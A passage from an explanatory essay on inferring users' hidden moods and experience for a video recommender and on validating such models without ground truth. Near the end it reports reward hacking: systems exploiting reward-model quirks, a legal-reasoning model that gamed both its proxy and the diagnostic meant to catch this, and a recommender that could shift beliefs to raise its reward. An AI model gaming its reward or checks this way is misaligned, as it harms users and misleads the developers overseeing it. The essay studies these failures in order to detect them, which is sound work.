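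Some recent results allow experiments to affect several states. Ni describes work by Sarkar and colleagues (2025) on models with both loops and hidden confounders. With three measured states and *k* experiments, one set of sufficient conditions lets up to (*k* − 2)/2 of the experiments directly affect any given state, so ten experiments allow four. This result would help an app whose experiments varied widely in what they changed. But almost anything a video app changes affects experience, so the number of experiments that affect experience will exceed the limit however many the app runs.

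### Recovering the states and their graph together

The grouping methods need indicators that each belong to only one state. *Causal representation learning* drops this requirement and tries to recover the hidden states and their causal graph together, often from raw data such as images. Its strongest results depend on interventions on the hidden states. A *hard* intervention sets a state regardless of its usual causes, while a *soft* one changes how the state responds to them.

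| Available experiments | Link from states to indicators | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One hard intervention on each state | Linear | The states and their graph |
| Two hard interventions on each state, plus ordinary data | Very general | The states, up to order and scale |
| Soft interventions on several unknown states at once | Linear | Each state mixed with the states that affect it |

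*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes the first result and adds that, in the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. The second result comes from the review in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025), and the third from *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025). For belief, experience and mood, the second result would require six experiments in addition to the ordinary logs.

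A recommender cannot perform a hard intervention on mood, which would mean setting each user's mood independently of what she had watched or believed. Its experiments are soft, and most affect several states. Under the third result, the variable that the analyst labels "mood" could therefore be a mixture of mood, experience and belief. An app that used this mixture as its reward might change users' beliefs to raise it.

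*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) studies the setting closest to a recommender's. It proves that the full graph among the states can be recovered without intervening on single states if the causal mechanisms change enough between environments. Each recovered state may still be mixed with some of its direct causes. The proof also requires the link from states to indicators to stay the same in every environment. In the video app, the feed affects clicks and ratings directly, so changing the feed breaks this condition.

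Differences between people can sometimes replace experiments. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The television may be faulty, or someone off camera may have the remote control. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be involved. Schur proves that recordings of people with sufficiently different habits can reveal their hidden actions, as long as who they are affects the outcome only through those actions. This assumption suits a remote control better than a mood, because users differ in how they react to a video as well as in what they do.

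The evidence that these methods work comes mostly from artificial data. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026), for example, is about cells, but it uses a synthetic benchmark to check whether its method recovers the true factors, which are known only in the synthetic data. Biologists can at least target individual genes. The app's developers could try something similar by improving playback to change experience, or by showing accurate crime figures to change belief, but they would have to argue that each change affects only its intended state.

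### Asking a language model to propose the factors

The methods so far leave the analyst to name the states. A language model can suggest names by reading what users write. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, combine this with a causal search in a method called COAT. To explain product ratings from reviews, for example, it repeats four steps:

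1. A language model reads a few reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes factors such as sweetness. It defines each one with criteria for scoring a review 1, 0 or −1, where 0 usually means that the review does not mention the factor.
2. A second language model scores every review on each factor.
3. A causal search, usually FCI, keeps the factors that still help to predict the rating once the others are known.
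4. The program finds the group of reviews whose ratings these factors explain worst, and the first model reads examples from that group to propose more.

Besides causes of the rating, the factors that survive can include its effects and other causes of those effects. Extra factors can also show which of two variables causes the other, when data on those two alone could not. Suppose that messages to the video app mention stuttering and dull presenters, that these problems are unrelated, and that both affect experience. If both also predict mood, but only through experience, then mood can't be a cause of experience. If it were, stuttering would not predict mood.

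#### Test results

Liu and colleagues built a test in which GPT-4 wrote 200 reviews of apples from known attributes. The correct answer had five factors, and a sixth, juiciness, was a decoy. When GPT-4 proposed the factors, a single round found three of the five on average and COAT found four. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step found 4.3, but its answers usually included the decoy. Scores that penalize both missed and wrong factors were almost equal, at 0.85 for COAT and 0.84 for step-by-step reasoning.

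COAT had a clearer advantage in finding causal directions. In a second test, the researchers used five causal graphs and measured how often each method correctly marked both ends of the link between two variables.

| Language model | Step-by-step reasoning | One round with a causal search | COAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 66% | 88% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 60% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 63% | 74% |

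Reasoning alone worked well when the graph matched common sense. DeepSeek-V3 was right 80 per cent of the time when taste affected the rating, but only 30 per cent of the time when a hidden cause affected both taste and the rating. COAT was right 80 per cent of the time in the second case. A user model needs to handle such cases, because we can't tell from common sense whether a particular app's users enjoy videos because they are in a good mood.

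The closest test to real user data used a marketing experiment in which mailing customers raised their visits to a website by 6.09 percentage points. The customers were real, but their social media posts were synthetic, and the test data included a confounder. COAT with DeepSeek-V3 adjusted for the confounder using factors from the posts and estimated an effect of 5.70 points. When DeepSeek-V3 chose the factors by itself, the estimate was 4.31 points. In another test, where the text contained no information about the confounder, COAT correctly declined to give an estimate.

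#### What COAT still assumes

COAT's guarantees require the language model to have some chance of proposing a useful factor whenever one is missing. They also require accurate scores with independent errors, and the usual assumptions of the causal search, including faithfulness. Liu and colleagues report that the errors were independent in the apple reviews. Their test supports this for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 the p-value for independence between errors and factors was 0.03, which would normally count as evidence against independence. The apple reviews were also probably easier to score than real ones, because a language model wrote them from a list of attributes.

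COAT also makes a larger assumption, that the text contains the states that matter. Its factors, like the message labels in the previous section, record only what a user wrote, so a frightened user who never mentions fear gets a 0, as does a calm one. A user who is angry about a stuttering video may also criticise the presenter, which links two unrelated factors. The causal search would then describe how people write reviews rather than what causes their states.

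The app's developers could still use COAT to find states they had not thought of. If many messages mention feeling unable to stop watching, the developers could write three survey questions about that feeling, use a tetrad test to check that the questions measure one state, and run an experiment that turns off autoplay. The language model would then supply only the idea, and the developers would learn the direction of any effect from the experiment.

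## Testing a learned user model without ground truth

A reviewer can't compare the moods inferred by a finished user model with the users' real moods, but she can run tests that a wrong model would probably fail. Simulations are a sensible first test because they need no new data.

### Recovering moods from simulated users

Developers know a simulated user's mood because they chose it. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a routine check based on this, called *parameter recovery*. The modeller picks parameter values, generates fake data from them, fits the model to that data and compares the estimates with the values she picked, then repeats this with many other values. If the estimates correlate weakly with the true values, or are consistently too high or too low, either the code has a bug or the data are too limited for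 the model.

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* used 200 simulated datasets, in which estimated learning rates correlated with the true values at 0.948. The accuracy of such estimates can vary between users, so the simulated users need to resemble the real ones. Wilson and Collins simulated people choosing between two slot machines, with one parameter for how consistently they picked the machine they valued more. The estimates of this parameter were good for values between 1 and 10 but worse outside that range, partly because very consistent people behave alike.

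The table shows the results of the check on the earlier model with two moods and three indicators, assuming a very large number of simulated users. In the last column, clicks and ratings are also directly linked, which raises the share of users in each mood who do both by four percentage points.

| | True value | Estimate, no direct link | Estimate, direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a good mood | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
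| Click rate, good / low mood | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.32 |
| High-rating rate, good / low mood | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.78 / 0.22 |
| Comment rate, good / low mood | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.26 |

The model fits the simulated data perfectly in both cases. With the direct link, it still recovers the overall share of users in a good mood but gets individual users wrong. Among those who click and rate highly but don't comment, 65 per cent are in a good mood, but the model estimates 86 per cent.

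Passing the basic check shows that the method works if the model is true. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* calls this self-consistency, which a model can have whether or not it reflects reality. Breaking the assumptions one at a time shows which conclusions depend on each, but not which assumptions real users violate.

### Finding other models that fit as well

Fitting software usually starts from a guess and improves it until no small change helps, so it can miss a better solution further away. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and plotting the best fit so far against the number of starts. When the curve flattens, further starts are unlikely to help. The reviewer should also compare the runs that reached the best fit. If those runs give different moods for the same user, the data do not determine that user's mood.

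Random starts can miss the most extreme answers. With only clicks and ratings, the two models in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.82 and 0.53 that a user who clicks and rates highly is in a good mood. If the reviewer instead searches all models that fit the data and in which a good mood raises both rates, the probability ranges from 0.49 to 1. At the upper end, everyone in a good mood clicks and nobody in a low mood does, so the "good mood" label only records whether the user clicked.

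The reviewer should also fit rival causal graphs. A *confusion matrix* shows in advance whether the data could separate them. To build one, she simulates data from each model, fits every model to each dataset and records which fits best. In the self-concept study, each model clearly fit its own data best. If two models fit each other's data equally well, the reviewer should report the answers from both. Milli and colleagues compared the values that three graphs implied for Twitter, but that comparison is different because the three graphs need not fit equally well.

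A narrow range shows that the answer is about the same under every model she tried. A graph that nobody proposed could still give a different answer, and the hidden state could still be something other than mood, such as a free evening.

### Predicting a measurement outside the training data

Developers usually test a model on users or weeks that they left out of training, which shows whether it can predict more of the same kind of record. A *held-out anchor* is a different kind of measurement that the developers never used in training, such as a question about mood from an outside survey firm.

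*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to predict which of an assistant's replies would get a "love" reaction. Across ten versions of the assistant, the predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions among real users. The correlation makes the model useful for deciding which version to release, but it does not show how users felt when they pressed the button.

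*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at the video company Kuaishou that was trained on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appeared on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those produced a click, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. In a seven-day randomised test in two parts of the platform, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 per cent, and that of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65 and 1.13 per cent. But the developers used the same question for training and testing, so the recommender may have learned which videos people enjoy or only which ones make them press "satisfied". A differently worded question, asked outside the app, would have been a stronger test.

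Even an outside survey can share errors with the training data. Suppose survey answers correlate at 0.6 with mood and at 0.5 with a habit of answering generously, and mood and the habit are unrelated. A model that inferred mood perfectly would correlate with the survey at 0.6, but one that perfectly inferred only the habit would still reach 0.5. The reviewer can reduce this problem by testing whether the model predicts week-to-week changes in each person's answers, since a stable habit does not affect those changes.

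### Why engagement is not enough

Clicks are a poor substitute for a held-out anchor, even though every app has plenty of them. Models that infer different moods can predict clicks equally well, as the two-indicator example shows. A model can also improve its click predictions by learning something unrelated to mood, such as when people get home from work.

A rise in engagement is no better as evidence, as the session-length example showed. Milli and colleagues chose not to report engagement results for their Twitter model, reasoning that if value differs from engagement, engagement figures alone can't show that they have measured value.

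*MTRec* claims to uncover users' internal satisfaction, but its evaluation relied mainly on engagement. Besides the simulated clicks and viewing time described earlier, it reported two other measures of behaviour: how well recommenders ranked products for Amazon customers, and a score that favours models which assign high probability to long sequences of interaction.

Li and colleagues collected survey answers, but they also interpret watch-time gains of about half a per cent as a sign of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization", which a seven-day test is too short to establish.

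### Making changes with known effects

If an outside study has shown that a change affects users' experience, making that change should also affect the experience the model infers. Suppose researchers asked people at random moments how much they were enjoying themselves and found that stuttering videos reduced enjoyment. The app can then fix the stuttering for a random half of its users and check that their inferred experience rises by about as much as stuttering lowered enjoyment in the study. A model that infers a rise of 2 points when the true rise is 10 would be misleading, even though it gets the direction right.

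A model that tracked only watch time might pass this test, because people may watch more when videos play smoothly. The reviewer also needs a change that affects only what users report. A compliment shown after the last video can't alter how the user found the videos while they ran. If the app shows the compliment to users at random and the inferred experience is higher for those who see it, the model is misclassifying politeness as enjoyment. This test is harder to interpret for mood, because a compliment may actually improve it. The delayed and outside questions described earlier can help separate a real change in mood from a change in reporting.

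A model that passes both tests has avoided two mistakes, but it may still respond wrongly to other changes. Even a well-chosen change can have side effects. Biechy and colleagues, who tested simulated users for bias by forcing failures, warn that tests on people would need randomised controls to separate changes in belief from fatigue, annoyance and distrust. The language model they used as the observer had a best AUC of 0.92 but lower accuracy, which they attribute to poor calibration. Such a model may rank users well but assign them the wrong probabilities, so the reviewer should check both.

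### Five kinds of validity evidence

Milli and colleagues recommend a broader checklist from the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a leading handbook for test designers. The checklist covers five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. The table shows how they apply to the video app.

| Evidence | Question for the reviewer | Example of a bad sign |
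|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the indicators cover everything that "mood" should include? | They respond to excitement but not to sadness |
| Cognitive processes | Do users act for the reasons that the model assumes? | Users press "like" to save a video for later |
| Internal structure | Do the indicators relate to mood and to each other as expected? | A miserable message raises the inferred mood |
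| Relations with other variables | Does inferred mood agree with other measures of mood, and less with measures of other things? | It correlates at 0.3 with a mood survey and 0.7 with free time |
| Consequences | What happens once the app uses the measure? | More users complain or leave |

The developers have to talk to users to get evidence about their cognitive processes. Designers of reading tests sometimes ask students to think aloud, to find out whether high scorers understood the text or just picked the longest answers. The developers could ask a few dozen users to do the same while they rate videos. This could reveal a motive missing from the graph, although people don't always know why they act.

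When checking a measure's relations with other variables, the reviewer needs evidence that it differs from them where it should, as well as evidence that it agrees. In Kuaishou's questionnaire, people who answered "satisfied" about a video engaged with it more than they usually did with videos, and people who answered "dissatisfied" engaged less. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid, but a questionnaire that measured only engagement would show the same pattern. A better test would include cases where satisfaction and engagement should differ, such as videos that people finish and then regret watching.

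Milli and colleagues tested only the internal structure of their model. They suggested comparing its results with users' survey answers but did not do so. Evidence about consequences is the hardest to get in advance because it depends on what the app does with the measure.

### When optimisation breaks the anchor

Suppose the app's developers survey a random sample of views and find that users enjoyed 70 per cent of the videos they finished and 20 per cent of those they didn't finish. They use these figures to estimate enjoyment solely from whether a user finished the video, then train the recommender to raise the estimate. The table shows what could happen to 1,000 views.

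| | At calibration | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos shown | 900 | 200 |
| Cliffhangers shown | 100 | 800 |
| Videos finished | 540 | 820 |
| Share enjoyed, among finished videos | 70% | 27% |
| Estimated share enjoyed, all videos | 47% | 61% |
| True share enjoyed, all videos | 47% | 26% |

In this example, users enjoy half of the ordinary videos, and finish 80 per cent of those they enjoy and 20 per cent of the rest. They enjoy only 20 per cent of the cliffhangers but finish 90 per cent of them, whether or not they enjoy them. No user's responses to either kind of video have changed. The anchor was accurate for the original mix of videos and failed because the recommender changed that mix. Without a new survey, the developers would see only the rise from 47 to 61 per cent.

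Users' responses can change too. Milli and colleagues point out that watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of value on Twitter once videos started playing automatically.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the general problem. Developers train a reward model on one set of responses, but optimisation can lead a system to produce responses that were rare or absent in that set. A reward model that predicts accurately on the original data may not perform well on the new responses.

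Recent evidence for this kind of failure comes from language models, whose results are easier to check than moods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common method in which researchers optimise a system against one reward model and also score it with a second, held-out one. The gap between the scores shows how far the system is exploiting quirks of the first model. The gap can understate this exploitation, because the second model may share some of those quirks.

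*Better Call Reward* (2026) optimised a model against a proxy for the quality of legal reasoning, then measured its true accuracy on 84 held-out cases. After optimisation, the model's answers had more of the surface features of good reasoning but were less accurate. The model also learned to exploit the diagnostic score built to catch this behaviour. The paper proves that if a proxy rewards only surface features and does not penalise abstaining, the best strategy is never to commit to an answer. The experiment was small and did not involve users' states, but it shows why developers need a check that the system is not being optimised to pass.

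### A schedule for fresh measurements

In the cliffhanger example, a hundred survey answers from randomly chosen views would reveal the problem. Chance would move the result by about 4 percentage points, while the gap between the estimate and the truth is 35 points. At Kuaishou's answer rate, getting a hundred answers would require at least a million views, so a small paid sample like the one described earlier would be better.

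One possible schedule is:

| When | Measurement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A survey covering every kind of video, including rare ones | Calibrate the anchor |
| Every week | An outside survey of a new random sample of users | Compare the answers with the model's estimates |
| At each major change to the recommender | The same survey for random groups with the old and new versions | Separate the effect of the change from seasonal effects |
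| After a change such as autoplay | Interviews and a new calibration survey | Find out whether the indicators have changed meaning |
| Every three months | A question the developers have not used before | Check whether they have tuned the system to the weekly survey |

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at POPROX, a news recommender for research. POPROX surveys its users before, during and after experiments, and rotates the questions over several weeks. Its users are unpaid volunteers, so the researchers have to limit how much they ask. The researchers know of little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts. The intervals in the table are therefore guesses, and the developers should adjust them once they see how quickly the estimates drift.

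Keeping the answers out of the training data is not enough if the developers also use them to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions with a hundred answers each, and users enjoy about half the videos in every version. The best result will be about 9 points above the average by luck alone. Repeatedly selecting versions this way slowly optimises the model against the survey, so the developers should use the weekly answers to choose versions and keep the quarterly question for audits. If they recalibrate the model with any of these answers, they need new ones to test it.
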